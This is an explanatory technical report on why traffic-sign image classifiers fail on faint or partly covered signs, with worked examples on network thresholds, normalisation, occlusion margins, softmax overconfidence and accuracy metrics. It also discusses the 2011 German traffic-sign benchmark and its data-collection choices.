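# How low contrast and partial occlusion defeat traffic-sign classifiers, and what has been done about it

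## How a traffic-sign classifier works and how its errors are counted

Traffic-sign recognition is a driver-assistance function that reads road signs through a camera and shows them to the driver. The camera usually sits near the inside mirror, and the sign appears on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). The function relies on an image classifier, a program that takes a small picture of one sign and outputs a sign type. Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. They make very few mistakes on standard test pictures. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, reports that the best entry in a German benchmark classified 99.46% of the pictures correctly. Classifiers do worse when a sign is faint, for instance because of fog or low sun, or when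 something hides part of it.

### From the camera to the dashboard

A detector searches each camera picture for anything that looks like a sign and draws a rectangle round it. The software cuts out this rectangle, called the crop. The classifier receives the crop, scaled to a fixed size, and returns a class, such as "speed limit 30". A sign 200 metres away covers only about 10 by 10 pixels of the picture, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm.

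*Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) already described a system that detects candidate regions by shape and colour, then classifies each region as a particular sign or rejects it. Some newer systems train detection and recognition together, as the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. That survey uses "recognition" for both steps, whereas *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) uses it only for classifying pictures of single signs. The subject here is classification, the step that assigns a class to a cropped image.

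A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, and a tracker links these images into a series called a track, so the classification need not depend on a single crop. One system for roadworks, described in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), accepts a speed limit only after following the sign for at least 15 frames with at least 80% agreement on the number, which takes at least 0.6 seconds at 25 frames a second. Requiring agreement across frames removes isolated errors. It helps much less when a branch covers the same digit during the whole approach, because the frames then tend to be wrong together.

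*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models on sale in the United States and found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed it. Such a system needs only one good view of a sign, but it may also retain a single wrong reading.

Many cars use a map as well as the camera because, as Bargeton and colleagues explained, a truck can hide a sign from the camera, while maps go out of date and lack the temporary limits at roadworks. Intelligent speed assistance, the speed-limit function in new cars, also uses both. According to the *Traffic Sign Display Indication* page of Mazda's owner's manual, the car shows the navigation system's limit if the camera recognises no speed-limit sign. Under this rule, the map can make up for a sign that the camera missed, but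 not for a 30 sign misclassified as an 80.

### Inside a convolutional network

Convolutional networks and transformers, a newer design, remain the standard choice for classifying traffic signs (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*). The winning entry in the German benchmark combined several convolutional networks. Stallkamp and colleagues list the layers of one of these networks, and its layout makes a good example.

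The network's input is a crop of 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values each, 6,912 numbers in all. The first layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights, here 7 by 7. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats this. A filter with positive weights on its left half and matching negative weights on its right half detects edges, because it gives a large sum where a bright area meets a dark one and a sum of zero on an even surface. A 7-pixel filter fits in 42 positions along a 48-pixel side, so each map measures 42 by 42. This layer produces 100 maps.

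Each sum then passes through an activation function, which commonly leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without this step, a stack of filter layers could compute only what a single layer of larger filters could.

In the next step, called pooling, the network divides each map into 2 by 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each, which shrinks the map to 21 by 21. Pooling loses some detail, but the result changes little when the sign sits a pixel further left.

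The network repeats filtering and pooling twice more. Later filters take the earlier maps as input, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner, a curve or the stroke of a digit. The last pooling leaves 250 maps of 3 by 3, or 2,250 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn these into 300 numbers and then into 43 scores, one for each class in the benchmark.

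The softmax function converts the scores into values that resemble probabilities. For a class i with score zᵢ it computes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Suppose a network with three classes gives "30" a score of 4, "80" a score of 3 and "stop" a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into 72%, 27% and 1%, and the network outputs "30". The percentages always add up to 100%, even for a crop that shows only snow. A plain classifier therefore cannot label a crop "unreadable" unless its designers add that option. Lazar and colleagues added a separate network that sorts crops into readable signs, unreadable signs and backs of signs. With help from a laser scanner, it identified 90% of the unreadable signs.

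The network's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them using crops whose class is known. For each crop, the network computes its answer, and a loss function measures how bad the answer was, usually as the negative logarithm of the value given to the true class. If the crop above shows a 30, the loss is 0.33; if it shows an 80, the loss is 1.33. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the loss, and the training program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. The team that won the German benchmark went through its training images about 25 times for each network. The network learns whatever patterns separate the classes in its training images, so if those images contain few snowed-over signs, training does little to make it learn patterns that remain visible under snow.

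Data augmentation means adding altered copies of images to the training set, each with the same label as the original. The usual alterations are small shifts, rotations and changes in size, but developers can also darken the copies or cover part of the sign.

### Signs come in families

Many classes look alike by design. The Vienna Convention of 1968 fixes a shape and a colour scheme for each kind of message. A danger warning is a triangle with a red border and a dark symbol, or in some countries a yellow diamond. Prohibitions are discs with a wide red border, and instructions are mostly blue discs with a white symbol. Signs of the same kind differ only in their symbol, so a 30 speed limit differs from an 80 only in the number in the middle.

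A few signs have unique shapes, so a driver can identify them from the outline. The usual stop sign is a red octagon, and the give-way sign is a triangle pointing down with no symbol.

Classifiers make some decisions on very little evidence. The outline and red rim cover much of a speed-limit crop, but they identify only the sign's family. To tell signs within that family apart, the classifier relies on the strokes of one or two digits, which are thin and may be only a pixel or two wide when the sign is far away.

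### Contrast and occlusion

Contrast is how far the brightness or colour of a sign's symbol differs from its background in the image. For brightness, a common measure is the Michelson contrast,

C = (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin),

where Lmax is the brightness of the lighter part and Lmin that of the darker part. It runs from 0, for a uniform surface, to 1. On a camera scale from 0 to 255, a clean speed-limit sign in daylight might have a white ground at 200 and black digits at 20, which gives 180/220, or 0.82. Fog pulls both towards the same grey. With the ground at 130 and the digits at 110, the contrast is 20/240, or 0.08.

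Road authorities also set minimum contrasts for signs. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) published a table requiring the white parts of a red sign to reflect at least three times as much light from headlights as the red parts. This is a minimum Michelson contrast of 0.5, measured at the sign, before haze or glare reduces it.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, it depends on just two brightness values, as *Perception of global image contrast involves transparent spatial filtering* points out, so a single glint on the rim can raise the result while the digits stay as faint as before. It is safer to use the average brightness of the symbol and of its ground. Second, the result can stay the same when the light dims. If the light drops to a tenth, the ground falls from 200 to 20 and the digits from 20 to 2. The contrast is still 0.82, but the gap between them has shrunk from 180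 steps to 18, and camera noise can now obscure it. Root-mean-square contrast, the standard deviation of the pixel values, falls as the light dims, provided the scale stays fixed and the software does not first stretch each picture to its own brightest point.

A sign is partially occluded when something hides part of it from the camera. The degree of occlusion is the share of the sign's area that is hidden, so leaves covering a quarter of the disc make it 25%. Someone has to estimate this share for signs on real roads. Lazar and colleagues used five levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and trained several networks to assign them. Their preferred network recognised 92% of occluded signs as occluded, but it put only 36% of the signs labelled 75% at that level. They attribute this to the similarity between neighbouring levels and to subjective labelling. A stated degree is therefore only a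 rough estimate for real obstacles, though it is exact when a researcher has painted the obstacle onto the image. The degree also doesn't show which part of the sign is hidden. Hiding a strip of the rim may not affect the classification, whereas hiding a much smaller patch on the left side of an 8 can make it look similar to a 3.

Carmakers' manuals list everyday causes of low contrast and occlusion. For low contrast, Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists driving into a low sun, dark roads and long tunnels, rain, fog and snow, faded signs, shadows, street lamps reflected in the sign and a fogged windscreen. For occlusion, it lists trees, mud, snow and frost, and Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* adds utility poles. Snow can cause both problems because a thin layer makes a sign faint and a thick one hides it.

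At night, a sign well lit by headlights can stand out sharply against the dark road, because its coating reflects the light back towards the car. Lazar and colleagues' system missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. These figures are weak evidence about classifiers, because they measure how well the system found signs, with help from a laser scanner. The team adds that cars drive more slowly at night and that distant signs are harder for human checkers to verify in the dark.

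This report covers unintended damage, not deliberate changes to signs, such as stickers or posters made to fool recognition systems.

### Counting the errors

Researchers test a classifier on labelled crops left out of its training data and record the results in a confusion matrix, where each row is a true class and each column is a predicted class. The following matrix is an invented example covering 1,000 crops, of which only 50 show an 80.

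| True class | Answer "30" | Answer "80" | Answer "stop" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 490 | 9 | 1 | 500 |
| 80 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 449 | 450 |
| Total | 510 | 40 | 450 | 1,000 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and accuracy is their share of all crops, here (490 + 30 + 449) / 1,000, or 96.9%. The other cells hold the errors, nearly all of which are confusions between the two speed limits. Accuracy counts these errors equally, although one kind is more serious. Mistaking an 80 for a 30 annoys the driver, while mistaking a 30 for an 80, which happened nine times, can lead to speeding, possibly past a school.

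Recall is the share of signs in a class that the classifier identified correctly. Dividing the diagonal cell by its row total gives a recall of 98.0% for 30, 60.0% for 80 and 99.8% for stop. Precision is the share of the classifier's answers for a class that are correct, which is the same cell divided by its column total. This classifier was right in 30 of the 40 cases where it answered "80", a precision of 75.0%. Its precision is 96.1% for "30" and 99.8% for "stop".

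Accuracy is 96.9% even though the classifier gets two out of five 80s wrong. This is because accuracy is an average of the class recalls weighted by the number of crops in each class, and the 80s make up only a twentieth of the crops. A macro average gives every class the same weight. The macro-averaged recall here is (98.0 + 60.0 + 99.8) / 3, or 85.9%, and the macro-averaged precision is 90.3%.

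Suppose, as a more extreme case, that the classifier mistook every 80 for a 30 and got all the other signs right except the one 30 it mistook for a stop sign. Its accuracy would still be 94.9%, but its macro-averaged recall would fall to 66.6%. Real collections of signs also have few examples of some classes, and Zhao and colleagues list rare classes among the field's main unsolved problems.

Macro averages can depend heavily on a few physical signs. The German benchmark kept 30 images of each sign, many of them nearly identical. In a collection built that way, 50 images of 80 km/h speed-limit signs could come from just two signs, and a hedge covering one of them could determine the recall for the whole class.

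Average accuracy hides poor results on rare conditions, just as it does on rare classes. If a classifier gets 99% of 900 clear crops right and 60% of 100 faint ones, its accuracy is 95.1%, and that figure doesn't show how poorly it does on faint signs. A condition split fixes this by giving separate error rates or confusion matrices for clear, low-contrast and occluded images. It requires a condition label for every test image.

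## Why faint and partly covered signs mislead a convolutional network

Low contrast weakens every feature of a sign, and some features disappear long before the sign becomes invisible. An obstacle leaves most of the sign intact, but it can hide the few features that distinguish the sign from similar ones, and it adds features of its own. Two small calculations on a 30 speed-limit sign show how each kind of damage changes the network's classification. They use invented numbers but follow the same steps as a real network.

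### How a faint digit disappears

Take a small patch of the crop where a black stroke of the 3 meets the white ground. Its pixel values are

x = m + c·p + n,

where m is the average brightness, p is the pattern of light and dark on a clear day, c is the strength of that pattern and n is camera noise. On a clear day c is 1. For the foggy sign described earlier, with a gap of 20 steps instead of 180, c is 0.11. For the dim one, with 18 steps, it is 0.10. Filters respond to the gap in pixel values, so for them the dim sign is as faint as the foggy one.

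If the weights of a filter w add up to zero, as in an edge detector, the average brightness cancels out and the filter's sum is

w·x = c(w·p) + w·n.

Here w·p is the filter's response to the clean pattern. Most networks then add a constant, called the bias, before the activation function sets negative numbers to zero. A negative bias works as a threshold, so the output shrinks faster than the contrast and reaches zero while some contrast remains. Suppose w·p is 10, the bias is −2 and there is no noise. The output is then 8 at full contrast (c = 1), 3 at half contrast and 0 at a fifth. If it shrank in proportion to the contrast, the last two values would be 4 and 1.6.

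As contrast falls, strong features remain detectable after weak ones have disappeared. The red rim is broad, so a filter might respond to it with 30 instead of 10. With the same threshold, its output is 28, 13 and 4 at the three contrasts. At c = 0.2 the later layers still receive evidence of a round sign with a red rim, but no evidence of the digit 3. The network is therefore most likely to mistake the sign for another speed limit.

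The threshold is useful on clear images because it suppresses weak responses to dirt, texture and noise. Training sets it to suit the contrast of the training images, and it does not adjust when the weather changes.

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, tested the effect of these constants. They trained networks with and without biases, then multiplied every pixel of the test images by a factor below 1. One of the networks was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With biases, its accuracy fell from 75.4% on the original images to 66.7% at a quarter of the pixel values, 47.3% at a tenth and 21.8% at a twentieth. Without biases, it was 73.8% at every factor. This is because halving the input to a network with no constants halves every sum, pooled maximum and class score, so the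 highest score remains the highest.

This is good evidence for the threshold mechanism, but dropping the biases would not make a classifier immune to bad weather. The test images had no added noise, and their pixel values cannot have been rounded to whole steps, because accuracy held at a factor of 0.0001, where an 8-bit image would be black. The test also imitates dimming, not fog, which adds light as well as weakening the pattern. The weights in a learned filter need not sum to zero, so this extra light can change the filter's output.

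### What normalisation can restore

Many networks contain a step called batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from the values of each feature, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) explains that at test time the network instead uses stored values averaged over the training set. The step therefore does not adjust to the low contrast of a new image.

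Suppose the stroke feature has a stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, with a learned scale of 1 and shift of 0. On a clear day the filter gives 10, which normalisation turns into (10 − 2) / 1 = 8. At c = 0.2 the filter gives 2, but the stored statistics stay the same and act as another fixed threshold, so the result is (2 − 2) / 1 = 0. If the network instead computed the statistics from equally faint images, the mean would be 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.2. The result would then be (2 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 8, the same as on a clear day.

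*Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf, 2021) calls batch normalisation "agnostic" to changes in the input at test time. The paper notes that group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately, copes better with such changes, but designers seldom use it. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposes keeping batch normalisation and re-estimating its statistics on unlabelled test images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization* reports a significant gain from only a few damaged images. However, those images must be damaged in the same way as the sign being classified, so statistics that a car gathers inside a tunnel are wrong as soon as it drives out into low sun.

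Rescaling also amplifies noise. Dividing the faint patch by c restores the pattern to full strength, but the noise becomes n/c. Suppose noise makes the filter's sum vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. At c = 0.2, the sum for the stroke is 2 ± 0.5 before rescaling and 10 ± 2.5 after, so the stroke now passes the threshold. On a blank part of the sign, the sum is 0 ± 0.5 before rescaling and almost never exceeds 2. After rescaling it is 0 ± 2.5, so the filter falsely detects a stroke in about 21% of places if the noise is normally distributed.

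Mali (2026), in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference*, encountered this trade-off with a small network that detects zebra crossings. Most of the values inside the network are either +1 or −1, so a feature is either present or absent, which makes the network an extreme test of the threshold mechanism. When Mali lowered the contrast of 524 dashcam frames to that of a cheap camera, accuracy fell to 47.7%, below the 55.7% that answering "crossing" every time would have scored. Stretching the contrast before the frames reached the network raised accuracy to 78.2%. The stretch ignores the few darkest and brightest pixels, so it still works when a lamp is in view. It never multiplies the contrast by more than 2.7, because a larger gain turned flat surfaces into striped texture. In the speed-limit example, a gain of 2.7 would raise c from 0.2 to 0.54 and the output for the stroke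 from 0 to 3.4, while false strokes would appear in about 7% of blank places instead of 21%.

Contrast stretching cannot recover a sign's number once glare has clipped both the digits and the background, meaning that both are too bright for the camera's scale. If glare adds 150 to every pixel of the clean sign, the digits rise from 20 to 170 and the background from 200 to 350, which the camera stores as 255. The gap shrinks from 180 to 85, but the number remains legible. If glare adds 240, the digits would reach 260 and the background 440, so the camera stores both as 255 and the gap is zero. A fogged sign with a gap of 20 steps still contains its number, but this sign is a blank disc, and stretching cannot restore the number because zero multiplied by any gain is still zero.

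### People and networks at low contrast

Human vision uses contrast gain control, which scales its responses according to the average contrast nearby. If networks fail at low contrast because their thresholds are fixed, people should cope better than networks as contrast falls. The best-known comparisons of the two date from 2017 and 2018 and used networks published between 2012 and 2016, so their accuracy figures are out of date.

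*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) compared five people with three convolutional networks at classifying photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each person judged 1,280 photographs at eight levels of contrast. They saw each one for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. At full contrast, the people, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 scored between 91% and 94%, and the older AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than the people did, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 still scored 17.5%, while the people and the other two networks were near the chance level of 6.25%.

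The result only partly fits the prediction. A fixed threshold can make a feature vanish, but how soon this happens depends on the network. One of the three networks matched human vision without contrast gain control. The team blames the training images, nearly all of which had full contrast. A larger follow-up, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), found that people outperformed three networks at low contrast by only "a small margin".

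Noise separated the networks from people far more than low contrast did. In the 2017 experiment, a moderate amount of added noise cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.9% to 44.0% and GoogLeNet's from 81.7% to 34.0%, while people's fell from 80.5% to 75.1%. For a sign at dusk, the noise left after brightening the image may therefore do more harm than the low contrast itself.

The 2018 study also trained networks on damaged images. A network trained on one kind of damage did much better than people on that kind but rarely improved on others. Even a network trained on every kind of damage except one type of noise scored only 11% to 14% on the missing type, against more than 70% for a network trained on that type. Adding darkened signs to a training set should therefore help with dark signs, but there is little reason to expect it to help with grainy ones. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive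 Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) takes its roughly 83,000 human trials from the 2018 study.

### How a small obstacle changes the answer

For the second calculation, suppose the 30 sign is clear but partly covered. Many networks, including ResNet-50, reduce the image to a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell holds the features found in one part of the image. The network averages the features over the grid and computes each class score from the average, so each score is a sum of contributions from the 49 cells, plus a constant.

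Whether the network classifies a sign as 30 or 80 depends on the difference between their scores, called the margin. Most cells add nothing to it because the rim, the background and the 0 look the same on both signs. Suppose four cells on the 3 each add 3 points in favour of 30 and the other 45 add none. The network then classifies the sign as 30 by a wide margin of 12 points.

If a leaf covers three of the four cells, their 9 points disappear and the margin falls to 3, which is still enough for a correct classification. But the leaf also has edges and curves. If these resemble the closed left side of an 8, each covered cell may add 2 points for 80. The margin is then 3 − 6 = −3, and the network classifies the sign as 80 with only 6% of the area hidden. In this example, the lost evidence lowers the margin by 9 points and the misleading evidence lowers it by 6, so neither would have changed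 the answer alone.

An obstacle's position matters more than its size. Suppose an obstacle hides ten random cells, a fifth of the grid, and adds no evidence for either class. On average it covers 0.8 of the four important cells, which lowers the margin from 12 to about 9.6. The chance that it covers all four is 0.1%. Real obstacles cover neighbouring cells, so they are more likely to cover all four, but most still miss the important cells.

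In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues trained 11 convolutional networks on the German benchmark and pasted ordinary stickers at random positions on images of five sign types. They matched the brightness, contrast and blur of each sticker to the photograph and repeated the placement 100 times. Up to five stickers, covering up to 20% of the sign, caused no significant drop in accuracy. The study also found that signs were more robust when their distinguishing features were spread out, with the stop sign the most robust of the five. These results are averages over random positions, so they give little indication of how accurate the networks are in the occasional case where a branch covers the first digit of a speed limit.

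The grid calculation is only an approximation, because the cells are not independent. Each cell draws on a region of the image called its receptive field, and in a deep network these regions are large and overlap heavily. An obstacle over one cell can therefore change the features in many others. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of only 0.32 between ResNet-50's final features for intact ImageNet pictures and those for the same pictures with a random quarter blacked out. Scattered black squares create new edges all over the image, and a simple sum over cells would underestimate the damage.

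### Lost evidence and misleading evidence

Experiments can separate the two effects by covering the same area with plain and with patterned objects. In *OASIC* (April 2026), Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt covered parts of cars in photographs with uniform grey or with cut-outs of foliage, smoke and rubble. The photographs showed 196 types of car, which, like speed-limit signs, differ only in details. Foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than the same amount of grey. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network showed why. With grey patches, these regions stayed on the visible parts of the car, but with foliage and rubble they often shifted to the obstacle itself. The classifier was a transformer, so the problem is not confined to convolutional networks.

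One remedy uses a separate program that compares the image with pictures of unobstructed cars, marks whatever doesn't belong and paints it grey. The program also estimates how much of the image is hidden and passes the image to one of several classifiers, each trained for a different degree of occlusion. This combination beat a classifier trained on clear images by 23.7 points and one trained on foliage-covered images by 18.5, measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of the image hidden. In the speed-limit example, painting the leaf grey would remove the 6 misleading points and bring the margin from −3 back to 3. However, the obstacles in these tests were pasted on, and the program has to recognise an obstacle as foreign. On a road sign, it might also paint over an unusual but genuine symbol.

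Patterned obstacles mislead some classifier designs more than others. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) pasted black boxes and zebra-striped boxes over more than half of the object in pictures from 23 classes. ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, classified 57.4% of the pictures correctly with black boxes and 26.7% with striped ones. Swin, a transformer, classified 78.5% and 76.2% correctly.

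Their study also covers obstacles with gaps, such as fences and leaves. Even Swin fell further behind people when thin lines or grids covered an object than when a solid box covered the same share of it. The difference was about 9 percentage points when 70% to 90% of the object was hidden. Swin divides an image into small patches, and the team suspects that lines and dots narrower than a patch contaminate nearly every patch, while a large box leaves some untouched. A bare twig may mislead a convolutional network reading a distant sign more than a post would, because the twig can be about as wide as the stroke of a digit.

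### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere in an image. A transformer instead cuts the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence every other, a step called self-attention. Because this influence depends on what the patches contain, a trained transformer can give little weight to a blank one.

An early comparison by Naseer and colleagues suggested that convolutional networks cope much worse than transformers when parts of a picture are hidden. They divided each picture into 196 squares and blacked out a random selection. With half of the squares hidden, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified 0.1% of the pictures correctly, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) repeated the test and found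 the same ranking. It also found that models combining an image transformer with a language model were fairly robust.

However, the method favours the transformer, because the black squares coincided exactly with its patches, leaving each patch either intact or completely blank. The networks also differed in training, and transformers of this kind usually train on heavily altered images. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) compared Swin with ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional design. ConvNeXt was only slightly less robust when less than half of the picture was missing. Most of the gap that Naseer and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from ResNet-50 and its training rather than from convolution itself.

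Results with real obstacles are more reassuring still. Kassaw and colleagues also trained the models only on fully visible objects and tested them on video frames in which one object hid another. Twenty people classified a sample of the same frames, and the team excluded the two who did worst. The best model was Swin trained with Mixup, which augments the training data by blending pairs of images.

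| Correct answers | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

From the first column to the last, ResNet-50 loses 17.4 points, Swin 16.8 and people 14.7. ResNet-50 is much worse than Swin throughout, but its drop is only slightly larger. The team found that models that did better on fully visible objects also did better on hidden ones, by roughly the same amount. None of them fell to anywhere near 0.1%. A developer choosing a model for a car would learn more from tests with photographed obstacles than from tests with black squares, and a later section covers a photographed-obstacle test with traffic signs.

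### When the deciding part is gone

A better classifier could avoid some of these errors, but not all of them. In the example with the leaf, one of the four cells on the 3 is still visible. If that cell shows the open left side of the digit, the sign cannot be an 80, and a better classifier would identify it correctly. If the leaf covers the whole left half of the digit, the remaining curves fit a 3 and an 8 equally well in many typefaces, and no classifier can then tell a 30 from an 80 from that image alone.

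A faint digit is recoverable if it differs from its background by 20 intensity levels and the noise is only 2 or 3 levels. It can't be recovered if it has been clipped, or if its contrast is so far below the noise that averaging along its strokes doesn't bring it out.

Training on damaged images shows that many failures are avoidable. In *Now You See Me*, Gunasekaran and Jaiman (2023) pasted patches of random pixels onto photographs of cars. ResNet-50, trained on clear images, identified 89.0% of the intact cars, 75.5% with 13% of the image covered, 62.0% with 23% covered and 44.1% with 33% covered. ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, did little better, identifying 45.7% at the highest coverage. Training ResNet-101 on images with patches of that size raised this to 72.9%. The test images were no easier, so at least 27 percentage points of the errors had been avoidable.

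Training with smaller patches achieved most of the gain. A network trained at only 13% coverage scored 70.6% at 33% coverage, and its accuracy on intact cars did not fall. But training and test used the same kind of patch, and Geirhos and colleagues' results on noise suggest the gain may be smaller for leaves or snow.

The number of unavoidable errors is harder to estimate. Kassaw and colleagues point out that even an ideal classifier must lose accuracy as information disappears, and they use human accuracy as an estimate of the ideal. By that standard, Swin has 2.8 points left to gain on objects that are more than half hidden. ResNet-50 trails people by 21.3 points on these objects, but by 18.6 on fully visible ones, so occlusion accounts for only 2.7 points of the gap. However, human accuracy underestimates the ideal. In the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on a particular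 kind of image damage outperformed people on it, so the images contained information that people did not use, at least when they saw each image for only a fifth of a second.

A classifier can still guess when the digit that distinguishes two signs is missing from the image. If 30 signs are ten times as common as 80 signs, always answering "30" is right in 91% of the undecidable cases, but wrong for every 80 sign among them. Only information from outside the image can settle such a case, such as a later frame in which the digit is visible or the speed limit stored in a map.

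### Why a wrong answer can have a high score

Softmax values often don't fall when the evidence is poor, so a driver-assistance system can't rely on them to filter out doubtful answers. Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores and includes no measure of how much of the sign was visible. With the leaf in place, the score for 80 is 3 points higher than the score for 30. Ignoring the other classes, softmax converts this difference into 95% for 80 and 5% for 30. A clear image of a distant 80 might give the same values.

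When a sign is so faint that every stroke feature falls below its threshold, the class scores come only from the network's constant terms, its biases. If these happen to make the score for 80 higher by 2 points, softmax gives 80 a value of 88%, and it does so for every equally faint sign. Geng and colleagues fed a completely black image to several well-known networks and found that they gave certain classes much higher values than others.

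Geirhos and colleagues found in 2017 that as contrast fell, networks increasingly favored a few of the 16 categories, while people kept using all of them. Under strong noise, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%. Bottles were not especially common in the training images, so the networks were not simply choosing the most frequent class. In a confusion matrix, this failure appears as errors from many rows concentrated in a single column.

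Ordinary training does little to prevent confident answers on unreadable signs. The loss for a clear 30 sign keeps falling as the score for 30 rises further above the other scores, so training widens that gap, and no crop is labelled "cannot tell". Including covered signs in the training set can help, even when too little of the sign is visible to identify it. If identical-looking crops are labelled 30 ten times as often as 80, the average loss is lowest when the network gives 30 a probability of 91% and 80 a probability of 9%, so its output reflects the uncertainty. This works only for the kinds of damage in the training set.

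A high score is still some evidence that a classifier is right. Mali's zebra-crossing detector reports "not sure" when its score is close to the decision threshold. On dashcam frames at their normal contrast, it was right 79.4% of the time when it had to answer for every frame. With the "not sure" option, it answered for only 50.8% of the frames but was right in 90.2% of those, which removed most of the errors.

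## The German benchmark of 2011 and its confusion matrices

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a public collection of cropped photographs of German road signs. Researchers in Bochum and Copenhagen compiled it for a competition in 2011, and it remains one of the most common tests for a new sign classifier. The photographs come from real roads and include real glare, reflections and graffiti. The labels give each sign's class and its position in the picture but not its condition, so it is hard to tell how many of a network's errors come from low contrast or occlusion.

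### How the team collected the images

Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about 10 hours of daytime video on different types of German road in March, October and November 2010. The camera recorded 25 frames a second with automatic exposure. Annotators marked the signs by hand, which produced 144,769 crops of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. The collection has only one track for each physical sign.

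The tracks ranged from about 5 to 250 images, depending on the car's speed. Using every image would have filled the collection with near-identical pictures of signs common in slow traffic, such as stop signs and low speed limits. The team therefore discarded every track with fewer than 30 images, then every class with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced images from each longer track. They kept 30 images instead of one because a sign's appearance changes as the car approaches. The sign is small and coarse at a distance and often blurred close up, and the light and any obstacles can shift along the way. This left 51,840 images of 1,728 signs in 43 classes.

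Three quarters of the signs in each class, chosen at random, went into the training set and the rest into the test set. All images of a sign went into the same set. The test set has 12,630 images, so at 30 images per sign it covers 421 physical signs, about ten per class. A class with the minimum of nine signs has about two in the test set.

Splitting by sign matters because images of the same sign are very similar. If a researcher instead puts a random 80% of all images into the training set, each test image has 29 other images of the same sign, and about 23 of them are in the training set. The network can then do well by memorizing a particular sign, including its dents, its background and the branch in front of it. Magnussen, Le and colleagues warn in *A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* that test images resembling the training images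 raise accuracy. They add that many test sets leave out some weather conditions or include only mild forms of them.

### Signs that come into view late

The rule about short tracks removed every sign that the annotators could mark in fewer than 30 images. At 25 images a second, 30 images take 1.2 seconds, in which a car travels about 17 metres at 50 km/h and 33 metres at 100 km/h. The rule would often remove a sign that emerges from behind a parked van just before the car passes, or one that thick fog hides until the car is close.

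GTSRB probably contains fewer of these signs than a driver meets on the road. This is an inference, because Stallkamp and colleagues don't describe the discarded tracks, and a track can also be short because the car was going fast or the sign stood just after a bend. The two rules together removed 688 signs, more than a quarter of the total, but some were removed only because their class was rare. The track-length rule also did not remove signs that stayed partly covered during a long approach. GTSRB certainly contains no night driving, so a high score on it is no evidence of how well a classifier recognizes signs lit by headlights.

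### Scores in 2011 and today

The winning entry was a committee of convolutional networks, trained on the original images and on versions with four kinds of contrast adjustment. It classified 99.46% of the test images correctly and made about 68 errors. The multi-scale network, a single network that combined fine and coarse features, classified 98.31% correctly and made about 213 errors.

Stallkamp and colleagues also tested people, dividing the test set among 32 volunteers, who averaged 98.84% accuracy. Because some volunteers may have received harder images than others, the team then gave eight people the same 500 images and had the best of them classify the whole test set over several sessions. That person scored 99.22%, making about 99 errors. The volunteers saw each crop in its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with stronger contrast, which gave them some help with faint signs.

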